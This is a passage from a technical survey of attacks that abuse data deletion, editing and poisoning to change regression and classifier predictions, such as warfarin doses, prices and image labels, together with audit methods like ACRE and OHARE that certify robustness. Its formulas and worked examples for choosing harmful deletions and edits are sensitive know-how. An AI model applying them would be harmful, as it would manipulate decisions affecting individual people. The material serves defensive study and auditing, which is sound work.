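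Their attack solves two nested optimisations. The inner one fits the regression to the genuine and poisoned records together. The outer one adjusts the inputs and values of the poisoned records to make the fitted model worse. They worked out from the gradients that a poisoned record should sit as far from the regression line as possible, and they observed that the most effective ones lie near the corners of the permitted input range, where leverage is high. Distance from the line and leverage are two of the three factors in the deletion formula. They also used this observation to build a faster attack, which draws points that resemble the training data, moves their inputs to the corners and sets their values to an extreme. The attacker needs only query access to the model and estimates of the inputs' averages and correlations, which is much the same information as a deletion attacker needs.

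In the medical data, the slower optimisation attack changed the recommended dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, by an average of 93% for three quarters of the patients and 359% for a tenth of them. The attack was indiscriminate, but Jagielski and colleagues note that the same mathematics could be used to target chosen predictions, which they leave to future work.

Deleting a record exactly reverses the effect of adding it. Adding (10, 5) to the four points on y = x lowers the prediction at x = 8 from 8.0 to 4.6, and deleting it restores 8.0. An attacker who poisons the data has more freedom than one who deletes records, because they can invent both the input and the value. An attacker who deletes is limited to the records already in the data, unless they planted some earlier.

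TRIM, the defence in the 2018 study, fits the model to the records with the smallest residuals, recalculates all the residuals and repeats until the selection stops changing. In the experiments, its errors stayed within about 1% of those of a model trained on clean data. Jagielski and colleagues also point out that TRIM may stop at a solution that is only locally optimal, and leverage can cause this. When TRIM has to keep four of the five points, the result depends on which four it starts with. If it starts with the four points on y = x, it permanently drops (10, 5). If it starts without (4, 4), it fits the line y = 1.15 + 0.4x, on which (4, 4) has the largest residual, so it drops that record instead.

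### UnAR: deletions aimed at one regression prediction

UnAR is meant to change a regression model's prediction for a target sample through deletions, a goal the 2018 study left open for additions. *Unlearning Attacks for Regression Learning* (2025) presents it as the first unlearning attack of this kind. The paper's first author, Jian Chen, also led the work on FedMUA, an attack that chooses records by their estimated influence on a classifier's loss at the target.

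UnAR first identifies the training records that most influence the target (influential sample selection), then causes the model to unlearn them (influential sample unlearning). According to the abstract, unlearning 0.5% of the data can make predictions deviate by over 35% on five public datasets.

The abstract omits most of what an operator would need to judge the 35% figure. It does not name the regression models or datasets, or state whether the attacker knows the parameters and the full training set, or whether the provider retrains or edits the model. It gives no figure for random deletions of the same size and does not mention defences. The phrase "can achieve" also leaves unclear whether 35% is an average over many targets or the result for the most favourable ones.

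A rough calculation for least squares with 10,000 records and 20 parameters shows why these details matter. The alignment between a record and a target can't exceed the geometric mean of the record's leverage and the target's own score, x_tᵀH⁻¹x_t. If both equal the average leverage of 0.002, the alignment is at most 0.002. If the attacker deletes 50 records (0.5%) that all reach this limit and all have residuals three standard deviations in the same direction, the prediction moves by about a third of the residuals' standard deviation. When the typical error is 20% of the predicted price, that is a change of less than 7%, even though these assumptions favor the attacker. A deviation of 35% would need another cause, such as records with unusually high leverage, many more parameters, a model that fits poorly, a prediction close to zero, or an unlearning algorithm that adds its own error. Each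 of these is plausible in real data, but they call for different safeguards.

UnAR's selection method is based on the observation that the influential records for a target "are generally located far away from the regression plane" (the equivalent of the regression line when there are several inputs). The deletion formula only partly supports this. Distance from the plane is a reasonable guide when all leverages are small and alignments don't vary much, because differences in influence then depend mostly on the residuals. But among the five points, the farthest from the line is (4, 4), whose deletion changes the prediction by 5.4%, while deleting (10, 5) changes it by 74%.

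The observation holds only partly if distance is measured from the plane fitted without the record. By that measure, (10, 5) is the farthest, at 5 units. But (1, 1) is second, at 1.29 units, just ahead of (4, 4) at 1.25, and deleting (1, 1) hardly affects the target because its alignment with x = 8 is close to zero. Any rule based on distance alone also picks the same records for every target, even though a record that raises one customer's price can lower another's. UnAR's selection step may well use more than distance, since the abstract describes the observation only as its motivation. An operator should still not assume that a deletion is harmless because the record is close to the plane.

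### Deep regression, where no closed formula holds

Neural networks also predict prices, ages and electricity demand. The derivation fails at its first step for these networks, because their predictions aren't a fixed weighted sum of the training values. However, Bertran and colleagues point out that the exact linear update still applies to linear regression on a fixed embedding, which is a list of features that an already trained network calculates from the raw input. If the embedding doesn't change after the deletion, the formula holds with the embedding in place of x. Embeddings often have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, which makes high leverage more likely.

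When the whole network changes, an attacker has only influence estimates to work with. *A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?* notes that these are imprecise for deep networks. Fisher and colleagues saw a sign of this when their influence estimates for the language model GPT-2, on a text-continuation task, did not stabilize as the sample grew. Their estimates for simpler regressions did stabilize.

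The provider has no closed formula either. *Deep Regression Unlearning* (Tarun, Chundawat and colleagues, 2023) proposes two approximate methods. In the first, Blindspot, the provider briefly trains a new, randomly initialised network on the retain set. This helper network learns the task only roughly and never sees the forget set. The provider then adjusts the original network so that it still predicts the true values for retained records, but matches the helper's outputs and the activity in the helper's last few layers for records in the forget set.

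The second method, Gaussian Amnesiac learning, replaces each forgotten record's value with a random draw from a bell curve fitted to the values, then fine-tunes the network on the altered data. Tarun and colleagues chose a bell curve because values such as ages bunch around a centre, and they found that uniform random values worked worse.

They tested both methods on AgeDB, a collection of 16,488 face photographs labelled with ages, by forgetting everyone in a given age band. The table below shows the results for ages 0 to 30. The last column gives the Wasserstein distance between the predictions on the forgotten photographs and those of a retrained network. This distance is the average amount by which one set of predictions must move to match the other.

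| Model | Error on retained ages | Error on forgotten ages | Distance from retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.69 | 8.11 | 11.39 |
| Retrained | 7.54 | 15.1 | – |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 7.59 | 10.40 | 7.40 |
| NegGrad | 23.01 | 30.47 | 12.82 |
| Gaussian Amnesiac | 7.51 | 13.73 | 3.74 |
| Blindspot | 7.63 | 18.27 | 1.90 |

NegGrad tripled the error on ages outside the deletion request and left the network further from the retrained model than it was before unlearning. Blindspot came closest to the retrained model in this test. For ages 60 to 100, Gaussian Amnesiac came closer, at 2.71 against Blindspot's 3.66.

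The ranking of the methods changed again on the electricity consumption data. When the forget set was the band of low values, Blindspot was by far the closest to retraining, at 0.13. When it was the band of high values, Blindspot was the farthest of the three methods tested, at 0.90, compared with 0.18 for plain fine-tuning. Tarun and colleagues attribute the mixed results to the many outliers in that band, and an attacker would naturally look for outliers.

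The results differed when Tarun and colleagues deleted data at random, removing 1,000 of about 7,200 sentence pairs scored for similarity. The original model was within 0.09 of the retrained one. The difference was also 0.09 after unlearning with Blindspot, and 0.28 with Gaussian Amnesiac, so by this measure neither method improved on leaving the model unchanged.

The five-point line shows how a replacement value can move a prediction in the wrong direction. Suppose the provider replaces the 5 in (10, 5) with a random value from a bell curve fitted to all five values, which has a mean of 3, and then refits the line completely. Since the record's alignment with the target is 0.68, the prediction falls on average by 0.68 × 2 = 1.36, from 4.6 to 3.24. Retraining without the record raises it to 8.0. To get the same result, the random value would have to be 10, about five standard deviations above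 the mean. A line is much simpler than a network, and Tarun and colleagues fine-tuned for only one pass on the photographs, so this example doesn't predict the size of the effect in practice, but it is a reason to test the method on isolated records.

Tarun and colleagues' experiments don't measure how a deletion changes the prediction for one chosen person outside the forget set. The Wasserstein distance couldn't reliably detect such a change, because it compares whole collections of predictions without tracking which prediction belongs to which person. If unlearning swapped a 20-unit price and a 90-unit price between two customers, the distance would be zero. The researchers also plot how far each prediction deviates from the retrained model's, but only for the forgotten records, which usually don't include the victim's in a targeted attack.

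## Auditing a regression for the smallest harmful deletion

The deletion formula gives the effect of a given deletion, but an auditor has to find the worst one. This means finding how far k deletions can move the prediction for this customer, and the fewest deletions that would push it past a harmful threshold. Showing that a model is safe is much harder than finding one harmful set of records, which is all an attack such as UnAR requires, because the auditor has to show that no such set exists within the deletion budget.

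Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024), in *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, define the largest shift as

$$\Delta_k(e) = \max_{|S| = n-k} \langle \beta_{[n]} - \beta_S,\, e \rangle.$$

Here β_[n] holds the coefficients fitted to all n records, β_S holds those fitted to a retain set S, and e is the direction of interest. The brackets multiply matching entries and add the results. For a threshold θ, the smallest harmful deletion has k_θ(e) records, the lowest k at which Δ_k(e) exceeds θ. If e picks out one coefficient, the formula audits that coefficient. Rubinstein and Hopkins remark that setting e to a new input audits a single prediction instead. Setting e = x_t gives the largest fall in the target's prediction, and e = −x_t gives the largest rise.

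The five-point regression is small enough to check every set. At x = 8, where the model predicts 4.6, the results are:

| Records deleted | Sets to check | Largest fall | Set that causes the fall | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.25 | (4, 4) | 3.40 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.40 | (3, 3), (4, 4) | 3.40 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.49 | (2, 2), (3, 3), (4, 4) | 3.40 |

If a fall of more than 0.3 counts as harmful, the smallest harmful deletion has two records. If a rise of more than 1 counts as harmful, deleting the single record (10, 5) is enough.

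This research comes from econometrics, where researchers worry about fragile conclusions and don't assume an attacker. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, recount how Broderick, Giordano and Meager removed 15 of the more than 16,500 households in a microcredit trial and got a statistically significant result of the opposite sign. An operator can solve the same maximisation problem to check whether a price would survive a deletion request as an economist solves to check whether a finding would survive a slightly different sample.

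### Why brute force fails

The number of sets grows too fast to check them all. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026) calculate in *Finding Most Influential Sets* that checking every set of 10 records out of 100 would take about 200 days at a millionth of a second per set, and that sets of 11 would take about four and a half years. Huang, Burt and colleagues estimate that checking every set of 16 households out of 16,500 would take over 10^46 years at one second per analysis.

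Moitra and Rohatgi proved that, under standard assumptions about computational complexity, any method guaranteed to work on every dataset has a worst-case running time that grows exponentially with the number of features. Their proof, cited in *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (Freund and Hopkins, 2023), covers a version of the problem in which records can also be partly removed. Practical methods therefore either search for a harmful set without a guarantee or give bounds that may be loose.

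### Greedy search

Broderick and colleagues' method, AMIP (Approximate Maximum Influence Perturbation, also known by its software name, ZAMinfluence), requires fitting the regression once and sorting the records once. For a given prediction, it scores each record by multiplying the record's alignment with the target by its residual, then adds up the k highest scores. This sum applies the ordinary influence function to a set of records, so it omits leverage and assumes that deletions don't interact.

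Interaction is why deleting (3, 3) and (4, 4) together lowers the prediction at x = 8 by 0.40, and not by the 0.31 that their separate effects add up to. Once (4, 4) is gone, (3, 3) fits the line worse than before: its residual has grown from 0.4 to 0.65. With fewer records left, its alignment with the target has also risen, from 0.12 to 0.17, and its leverage from 0.22 to 0.27. The single-record formula now gives

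$$-\frac{0.17 \times 0.65}{1 - 0.27} = -0.15,$$

which, with the 0.25 from deleting (4, 4), makes the total of 0.40.

In 2021, Kuschnig, Zens and Crespo Cuaresma proposed a stepwise search that deletes the record with the largest exact effect, refits the model, recalculates every remaining record's effect and repeats. To lower the prediction at x = 8, the search deletes (4, 4), then (3, 3), then (2, 2). At each step, the records deleted so far match the best set of that size in the table.

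### When greedy search misses the worst set

Several papers from 2024 examine how these searches fail. In *Most Influential Subset Selection*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) study the auditor's target, a linear regression's prediction at a chosen input. They prove that AMIP can miss even the single most influential record because it ignores leverage. Correcting each score for leverage solves that problem, but adding up the corrected scores can still fail in two ways.

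One is amplification, where a group of similar records has far more effect together than separately. If the data contain c identical copies of a record with leverage h, then

$$\frac{\text{effect of deleting all } c \text{ copies}}{\text{effect of deleting one}} = \frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch}.$$

With two copies and a leverage of 0.4 each, the ratio is 1.2/0.2 = 6. While one copy stays in the data, it holds the fit in place, so an operator who assesses each request separately could approve the first as nearly harmless.

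The other is cancellation, where two records each raise the prediction when deleted alone but raise it less together than one of them does alone. Hu and colleagues prove that the stepwise search handles cancellation in pairs if the most influential single record belongs to the best set. The search can't undo a bad first choice, so it still fails in some cases of amplification.

The five points contain such a failure at a different target, x = 1.5, where the model predicts 2.0. The stepwise search first deletes (10, 5), because that single deletion lowers the prediction most, to 1.5. The remaining records all lie on y = x, so further deletions don't change the prediction. Deleting (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4) instead leaves a line through (1, 1) and (10, 5), and the prediction falls to 1.22. An auditor with a threshold of 1.4 who relied on the stepwise search would wrongly conclude that no set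 of deletions could cross it.

Huang, Burt and colleagues tested on ordinary datasets whether each method could find a set of at most about 1% of the records whose deletion reverses the sign of a regression coefficient. In one dataset, which relates house prices in Ames, Iowa, to swimming pool area, deleting 3 of 340 homes changes the slope from 207.78 to −6.66. The stepwise search found these three homes, but AMIP and its leverage-corrected version did not. In gene-expression data with 65,539 records, the stepwise search found 172 whose deletion reverses the sign, and the two additive methods again found no such set.

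The stepwise search passed every test in the study. On a simulated dataset of 75,000 records and 50 features, it took 75.5 seconds, compared with 0.03 seconds for AMIP. Huang, Burt and colleagues could make it fail only with artificial arrangements of data. This is less reassuring for an operator than for an economist, because an operator's attacker may be able to contribute records that create such an arrangement. A method also passed the tests if it found any small set that reversed the sign, which is easier than finding the smallest one.

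Konrad and Kuschnig have since found an exact search for a narrower problem, the effect of deletions on one coefficient. They first subtract from the chosen feature and from the values whatever the other features predict. The effect of deleting a set T is then a ratio,

$$\hat\beta - \hat\beta_{-T} = \frac{\sum_{i \in T} w_i}{\sum_{i \notin T} c_i},$$

where w_i is the record's adjusted input times its residual, and c_i is the square of the adjusted input. The algorithm starts with a guess η for the largest possible ratio, scores each record by w_i + ηc_i and selects the k highest. The ratio for that set becomes the next η, and the process repeats until the set stops changing. Konrad and Kuschnig prove that it ends at the best set, and each round takes time proportional to the number of records.

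The proof treats the adjustment for the other features as fixed, but a full refit would redo it after the deletion. This matters little when all leverages are small. In the five-point regression, the adjustment subtracts the averages, 4 and 3. If these stay fixed, deleting (10, 5) raises the slope from 0.4 to 0.57, whereas a full refit raises it to 1. A customer's price also depends on all the coefficients, so the exact search doesn't yet answer the auditor's question.

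### Why a harmful set is only half an audit

If a search finds 50 deletions that together change a regression's result, fewer might also be enough. Freund and Hopkins found published studies that overlooked this possibility. One, on incarceration in the American South, used AMIP and reported that at least 19% of the data would have to be removed to change its result. Freund and Hopkins changed it by removing less than 6%.

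A general-purpose optimisation solver can find a harmful set of deletions and a lower bound on the size of the smallest one. In tests on regressions with two or three features, the size of the set often matched the bound. With more features, the solver frequently gave no useful lower bound in a reasonable time. Moitra and Rohatgi's earlier algorithms also went no further than three features, and a pricing model usually has many more.

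### How ACRE certifies a lower bound

Rubinstein and Hopkins's algorithm ACRE (Algorithm for Certifying Robustness Efficiently) calculates an upper bound on the damage that any k deletions can do, without searching for the worst set. If the bound is below the threshold, k deletions are safe.

ACRE first rescales the inputs so that the Hessian becomes the identity matrix, which leaves the predictions unchanged. Let X_i be a rescaled input, R_i its residual and T the deleted set. Let Σ_T be the sum of X_iX_iᵀ over T, which is the curvature that the deletion removes. The exact effect then splits into two parts:

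$$\langle e, \beta - \beta_S \rangle = \sum_{i \in T} R_i \langle X_i, e \rangle + \Big\langle (I - \Sigma_T)^{-1} \Sigma_T e,\ \sum_{i \in T} R_i X_i \Big\rangle.$$

The first sum is AMIP's estimate. It involves no interactions, so sorting the records gives its exact maximum, A_k. The second part contains the leverage and interaction effects, and maximizing it would mean searching through the sets again.

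ACRE instead bounds the second part by the product of three quantities: the most that the lost curvature can amplify the effect, the length of Σ_T e, and the length of the sum of R_iX_i. Bounding each quantity reduces to the same problem of finding how long the sum of any k of n given vectors can be.

The squared length of such a sum is the total of the inner products between all pairs of its members. ACRE lets every vector choose its own k best partners, adds up the inner products for each vector, and keeps the k highest totals. A real set can't exceed this figure, because all its members have to share the same partners. The figure may be too high, but never too low. Applied to the three quantities, it gives the ceiling

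$$U_k = A_k + \frac{M_k^{XR}\, M_k^{Xe}}{1 - M_k^{XX}},$$

where M^XR limits the sum of R_iX_i, M^Xe limits Σ_T e and M^XX limits Σ_T itself. The formula works as long as M^XX is below 1. The auditor increases k until U_k passes the threshold, and that k is a certified minimum for the number of deletions needed.

On the five-point regression, the certificate is valid but too loose to be useful. For one deletion, the ceiling on the fall in the prediction at x = 8 is 4.22, while the true maximum is 0.25. The record (10, 5) has a leverage of 0.92, so the correction is divided by 0.08, which makes it 12.5 times larger. For two deletions, M^XX exceeds 1, so ACRE gives no ceiling.

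The ceiling is much closer to the true maximum on larger datasets without extreme records. Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that it comes close when the inputs have no heavy tails, the target values follow a linear trend with normally distributed errors, there are many more records than features, and k is not too large. Even without these assumptions, the ceiling is never below the true maximum.

### OHARE and models with categories

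If a regression has yes-or-no columns for categories such as postcodes, deleting every record in a category makes the amplification in ACRE's bound infinite. ACRE therefore fails once k reaches the size of the smallest category, however stable the other coefficients are.

The second algorithm, OHARE, subtracts each category's average from the inputs and values of that category's records, then fits the remaining coefficients, which come out the same as in the full regression. Deleting a record now affects the fit both directly and indirectly, by shifting the average subtracted from the category's remaining records. OHARE computes upper bounds on both effects for every category and every possible number of deletions within it. It then uses dynamic programming, adding one category at a time, to find the most harmful way to divide k deletions among the categories.

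OHARE assumes that e is zero in the category columns, but a whole customer record has nonzero entries there. The algorithm can therefore certify the coefficient for floor area in a house-price model, but not the predicted price of one house in one postcode. It could certify the difference in predicted price between two houses in the same postcode, since their category entries cancel.

Rubinstein and Hopkins ran OHARE on 14 regressions from published economics studies and asked how many deletions would reverse the sign of the main coefficient. Three of the results show how much the certificates vary:

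| Regression | Records | Smallest known set that reverses the sign | Certified minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash Transfer, one of the smaller regressions | 4,543 | 5 | 5 |
| Nightlights | 3,895 | 110 | 29 |
| Cash Transfer, one of the larger regressions | 10,368 | 555 | 178 |

The Nightlights study tests whether democracies publish more accurate estimates of economic growth than dictatorships. Its regression has 209 columns, over 200 of which encode categories. The stepwise search found 110 records whose removal reverses the study's conclusion, and OHARE certified in 25 seconds that reversing it requires removing at least 29. The minimum is therefore between 29 and 110, but its exact value is unknown.

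In the first Cash Transfer regression, the upper and lower bounds are equal, so the smallest harmful deletion is exactly five records, about 0.1% of the data. A tight certificate can thus confirm that a model is fragile. In the last regression, the smallest harmful deletion is between 1.7% and 5.4% of the records. That range is wide, but an operator who never honours more than 100 deletions between audits wouldn't need to narrow it.

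### An audit procedure

For a linear regression, these methods combine into a procedure that an operator can run before accepting deletion requests:

1. **Choose the targets and the threshold.** Targets should include customers in sparse parts of the data, where a few records can have high leverage. The threshold is the change in price or score that would harm someone, and it needs a value for rises and another for falls.
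2. **Run the stepwise search in both directions.** If it crosses the threshold within the deletion budget, the model is vulnerable, and the auditor has a list of the records responsible. It is worth repeating the search on the records that a single household or company could ask to delete.
3. **Run the certificate.** ACRE suits models without categories, and OHARE suits individual coefficients in models with them. Memory is the main constraint, because the algorithms store three tables with a row and a column for every record. Rubinstein and Hopkins' implementation handled up to about 30,000 records with less than 64 GB.
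4. **Read the gap.** Suppose the certified minimum is 29 and the search found a harmful set of 110. Then 28 deletions are safe, the wrong 110 are harmful, and anything in between is undecided. If the deletion budget falls in the undecided range, the operator can lower the budget, look for a better bound or use a model with a guarantee built in.

The provider can subtract each deletion it honours from the certified number. If any 28 deletions are safe and the provider has honoured 10, any 18 more are still safe relative to the original prediction, as long as nobody has added or edited records in the meantime. The certificate covers only deletions, and Rubinstein and Hopkins list other changes to the data as a problem for future work.

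It also assumes that the provider refits the model after a deletion. If the provider instead applies a single second-order update for the whole forget set, using the full-data Hessian, AMIP gives the exact worst case for that update. A later refit can still produce the full change.

### Neural networks

No comparable audit exists for a neural network that predicts prices. ACRE and OHARE depend on the exact formula for least squares, and Rubinstein and Hopkins leave even logistic regression to future work.

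An auditor can search for a small harmful deletion, but the search is unreliable. Hu and colleagues tested a stepwise search on a small network that classifies handwritten digits, averaging five training runs. It found sets with more influence than those found by a one-pass ranking, but nobody knows how far they were from the worst sets. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) gives another reason for caution. Small networks trained only on images chosen using first-order influence scores did worse on new images than networks trained on a random selection. That experiment chose data for training rather than deletion, but an auditor would be relying on the same kind of score.

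*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) follows the whole training process and calculates a region that contains every set of parameters the network could reach under any permitted deletion. If all the parameters in that region give a customer an acceptable prediction, the method certifies that no permitted deletion can harm that customer. It never certifies an unsafe prediction, but it may fail to certify a safe one, so a failed certificate is not evidence of an attack.

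*Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) pursues a related goal, limiting how far removing each record can move a model. For training with added noise, its full guarantee covers only ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients), and the paper identifies non-linear training as the main obstacle for deep networks. Its experiments on images with depth measurements kept the network's features fixed and trained only the final linear layer.

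An operator could audit such a model by running ACRE on the last layer. But if the deleted records also helped train the fixed part, the certificate does not account for their influence there, and the result holds only until the provider retrains the whole network.

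## Choosing or editing training records to make a classifier err on chosen inputs

A classifier returns a label, so an attacker only has to push the target across the boundary between two labels. Suppose the provider of the five-point regression turns its predictions into credit ratings and counts 4.5 or more as high. The customer at x = 8 scores 4.6. Deleting (4, 4) lowers that score by only 5.4%, to 4.35, but changes the rating to low. The same deletion lowers the score of a customer at x = 10 from 5.4 to 5.15, and the rating stays high. An attack's success rate therefore depends partly on how close the chosen targets are to a boundary.

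### Deleting genuine records

Deep networks have no exact formula for the effect of a deletion, so an attacker has to search. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Static and Sequential Malicious Attacks in the Context of Selective Forgetting*, consider an attacker who neither adds to the training data nor alters it, but can request the deletion of any of P training records. Each record has a switch ω_p that equals 1 for deletion and 0 otherwise. Choosing the switches is a two-level optimisation:

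$$\min_{\omega \in \{0,1\}^P} \max\Big(0,\ \max_{c \neq y} F_c(x_t; \theta_u) - F_y(x_t; \theta_u)\Big), \qquad \theta_u = \theta^* + H^{-1} \sum_{p=1}^{P} \omega_p \nabla \ell(z_p, \theta^*).$$

The equation on the right is the inner level, where the provider's unlearning method (here the second-order update) computes new parameters from the switches. F_c is the network's score for class c under those parameters, and y is the wrong label that the attacker wants for the target. The outer level is a search for the switches that minimise the target's highest score among the other classes minus its score for y. This difference reaches zero when the two scores are equal.

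There are 2^P ways to set the switches, too many to try. Zhao and colleagues instead let each switch ω_p take any value between 0 and 1 and pass it through a steep S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + exp(−φ(2ω_p − 1))), where φ controls the steepness. The loss then varies smoothly with the switches, so gradient descent can adjust them. The attacker then requests the deletion of every record whose switch is at least 0.5. As with the stepwise search in regression, a successful attack shows that the model is vulnerable but doesn't establish the minimum number of deletions needed.

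The experiments covered five unlearning methods: SISA, first-order updates, second-order updates, unrolling SGD and amnesiac unlearning. Unrolling SGD computes the forget set's gradients at the network's starting parameters and adds them to the trained parameters. Amnesiac unlearning stores the parameter changes from each training batch, then subtracts the changes made by batches that contained records from the forget set. The table gives the share of attempts in which the target received the attacker's label, for random and chosen deletions. The Diabetes dataset contains 70,692 health survey responses.

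| Unlearning method | Diabetes, random | Diabetes, chosen | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Second-order | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| Unrolling SGD | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.78 |
| Amnesiac | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.74 |
| SISA | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.67 |

The SISA row matters most to a provider who retrains. SISA is exact, so the 67% success rate on CIFAR-10 can't come from errors in an approximate update, although randomness in retraining may contribute. On Diabetes, nearly half of the targets received the attacker's chosen label even after random deletions, so choosing the records added only 27 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues don't report the number of deletions alongside these rates, so it is hard to tell how many an attacker would need. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, they deleted between 1% and 5% of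 the training images, all from one class. Success rose with the number of chosen deletions, while random deletions from the same class had little effect. Even 1% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images is 500, more than most individual requesters would own.

Redundant data offer some protection. Zhao and colleagues grouped similar records into clusters and kept either 10% or 50% of each cluster. Deleting the same number of records did more damage when they had kept only 10%. Similarly, the record (10, 5) has so much influence because no nearby record has the same effect.

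The attacks also affect inputs other than their targets. After a successful attack on one input, Zhao and colleagues checked the inputs most similar to it. In groups of 50, the same deletions gave the attacker's label to all of these inputs on Diabetes and to 85% on CIFAR-10. The deletions also changed the predictions for many inputs in randomly chosen groups, though not as many. Zhao and colleagues present this as a sign of the attack's strength, but it would be a drawback for an attacker who wants to harm one customer unnoticed.

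An attacker without the model's parameters can plan the deletions on a substitute network. Across three types of image network, such plans caused some wrong label in 68% to 100% of attempts. Plans made for one unlearning method also worked against another, with success rates between 88% and 100% on the Diabetes dataset. The three methods in this transfer test were all gradient-based corrections to a trained model, and none retrained it. The result therefore need not conflict with the five-point regression, where gradient ascent and retraining can move a prediction in opposite directions. The test is also no evidence that a plan made for one of these corrections would work against SISA.

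Zhao and colleagues also prove a limit on how far deletions can move the parameters. If no record's loss rises faster than a rate L, and every record's loss curves upwards by at least M in every direction, then deleting k of N records moves the best-fitting parameters by at most 2Lk/(MN). For a given k, this limit shrinks as the dataset grows. Least squares doesn't meet the conditions, because the squared error of a single record is flat in any direction that leaves that record's prediction unchanged. In the five-point regression, deleting (10, 5) raises the slope from 0.4 to 1.

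Deletions can harm a whole group as well as one person. Zhao and colleagues trained a model on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, and randomly deleted up to half of the records of white defendants, the minority group in their experiment. The gaps between black and white defendants widened on both demographic parity, which compares how often each group receives a given prediction, and equalized odds, which compares the groups' error rates. An attacker who chose which records to delete might do more harm with fewer deletions. An attacker would need an organised campaign to delete half of a group's records, but the same loss could happen without malice if one group used its deletion rights much more than another.

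### Tampering with other people's requests

The second attack in the 2023 paper is for an attacker who owns no training data but can alter other people's requests before the provider processes them. The requests arrive one at a time, each to add, delete or modify a record. The attacker can slightly change the data in an addition or modification, or turn a deletion into a modification that leaves an altered record in the training set. The attacker must decide whether to tamper with each request as it arrives, because it can't be altered once it has gone through.

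Zhao and colleagues treat this as a control problem, in which each action changes the state that later actions start from. The state consists of the current parameters and the incoming request. The attacker looks for a policy Φ, a rule that picks a change for each state, and for the moments at which to use it:

$$\min_{\Phi,\, k}\ \mathbb{E} \sum_{t} \gamma^t\, \lVert \theta_{t+1} - \theta_{\text{tar}} \rVert_2 \;+\; \sum_t k_t.$$

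Here θ_tar is a target model that already makes the errors the attacker wants, k_t is 1 if the attacker tampers at step t and 0 otherwise, and γ gives less weight to later steps. The first sum keeps the provider's model close to the target model. The second penalises frequent tampering, which could attract attention. The attacker doesn't know which requests will come next, so the policy learns from estimates based on past requests.

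Over 300 requests, the attack steadily brought the model closer to the target model on three datasets, while random changes and untouched requests didn't. Tampering only at selected steps brought it almost as close as tampering at every step. These results are distances between parameters, not counts of wrong labels, and two models with similar parameters can still classify an input near a decision boundary differently. The attack also depends on access to other people's requests in transit, which a provider can prevent with ordinary message security, without changing its unlearning method.

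### Deletions that help a disguised input succeed

An adversarial example is an input with small, deliberate changes that make a classifier err, such as a photograph with slightly altered pixels. The usual defence, adversarial training, trains the model on altered inputs so that it learns to classify them correctly. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Robustness in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, found that deleting 2% to 10% of the training data, even at random, weakens this defence. In their attack, AdvUA, the attacker chooses the deletions so that the model misclassifies an altered version of a particular image that it previously classified correctly.

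AdvUA looks for training records near the target, comparing the features in the network's last layer before the output. Removing them leaves the target in a sparse region, where the model has learned little about where the boundary should be. Not all neighbours are equally useful to the attacker. If h_i and h_t are the features of a training record and the target, AdvUA scores the record's direction by

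$$\frac{(h_i - h_t) \cdot \nabla_h \ell}{\lVert h_i - h_t \rVert \, \lVert \nabla_h \ell \rVert},$$

where ∇_hℓ is the direction in which the target's loss rises fastest. The score is close to 1 for a record on the side towards which the disguise pushes the target. The attacker deletes these records first, because they help the model hold the boundary there.

The tests used targets on which the disguise had failed before any deletion. After 100 deletions per target (0.2% of the training images), the disguise succeeded on about 88% of the CIFAR-10 targets. Deleting the nearest neighbours without considering direction was far less effective, and random deletion was even less effective. The attack also worked against SISA, with a success rate of about 66% after 50 deletions. An operator who relies on adversarial training should retest the model's robustness after honouring deletion requests,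 since accuracy on ordinary inputs doesn't measure it.

AdvUA can delete any training record. To reproduce these results, a real requester would need to control many records that resemble the target and be able to alter the target before the model classifies it. Knowing the model's parameters is less important. In a test on ImageNet using networks without adversarial training, alterations designed on a substitute network made a different network misclassify 61% of targets. The rate rose to 96% after the attacker had that second network unlearn 30 records chosen using the substitute.

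The same deletions can help an attacker copy a model by training another on its predictions. In a test on Iris, a very small dataset of flower measurements, the deletions raised the copy's accuracy from 45% to 86% when the attacker made 100 queries, but only from 86% to 92% with 400 queries.

### Editing records instead of deleting them

A service that accepts corrections gives an attacker more options. The attacker in Qian and colleagues' work asks for small changes to training images, citing a problem such as noise. The labels stay the same. The attacker chooses an edit δ_p for each of P training images x_p so as to maximise the number of target images x_s that receive the wanted labels y_s:

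$$\max_{\delta_1, \dots, \delta_P} \sum_{s=1}^{S} \mathbb{1}\big[F(x_s; \theta_u) = y_s\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \delta_p \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon \ \text{ for every } p.$$

The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The condition limits how much any single pixel value can change. Qian and colleagues mostly set ε to 8/255, so a colour value on the usual scale from 0 to 255 can change by at most 8, which is hard to see.

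A count of successes has no useful gradient for an optimiser, so the attack instead uses a margin between class scores, much like the one for deletions. The provider's unlearning method is a constraint in this optimisation. If that method is the second-order update, its formula takes the images x_p as the original records and the edited images x_p − δ_p as the corrected ones.

Through the update, each pixel of each edited training image affects the parameters, which in turn affect the targets' scores. The attacker starts with random edits, calculates the model that the provider would produce, measures its margin on the targets and adjusts the edits to reduce that margin. The attacker then cuts back any edit that exceeds the limit and repeats the cycle. The attack needs only the Hessian's product with a vector, which takes much less memory than storing the full Hessian.

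Tiny edits to many training images can work because their effects on the model add up. Qian and colleagues explain that the edited images must together produce nearly the same gradient as the target image would if it had the wrong label. The edited images can still look like ordinary dogs, even though training on them makes the network classify a particular bird as a dog.

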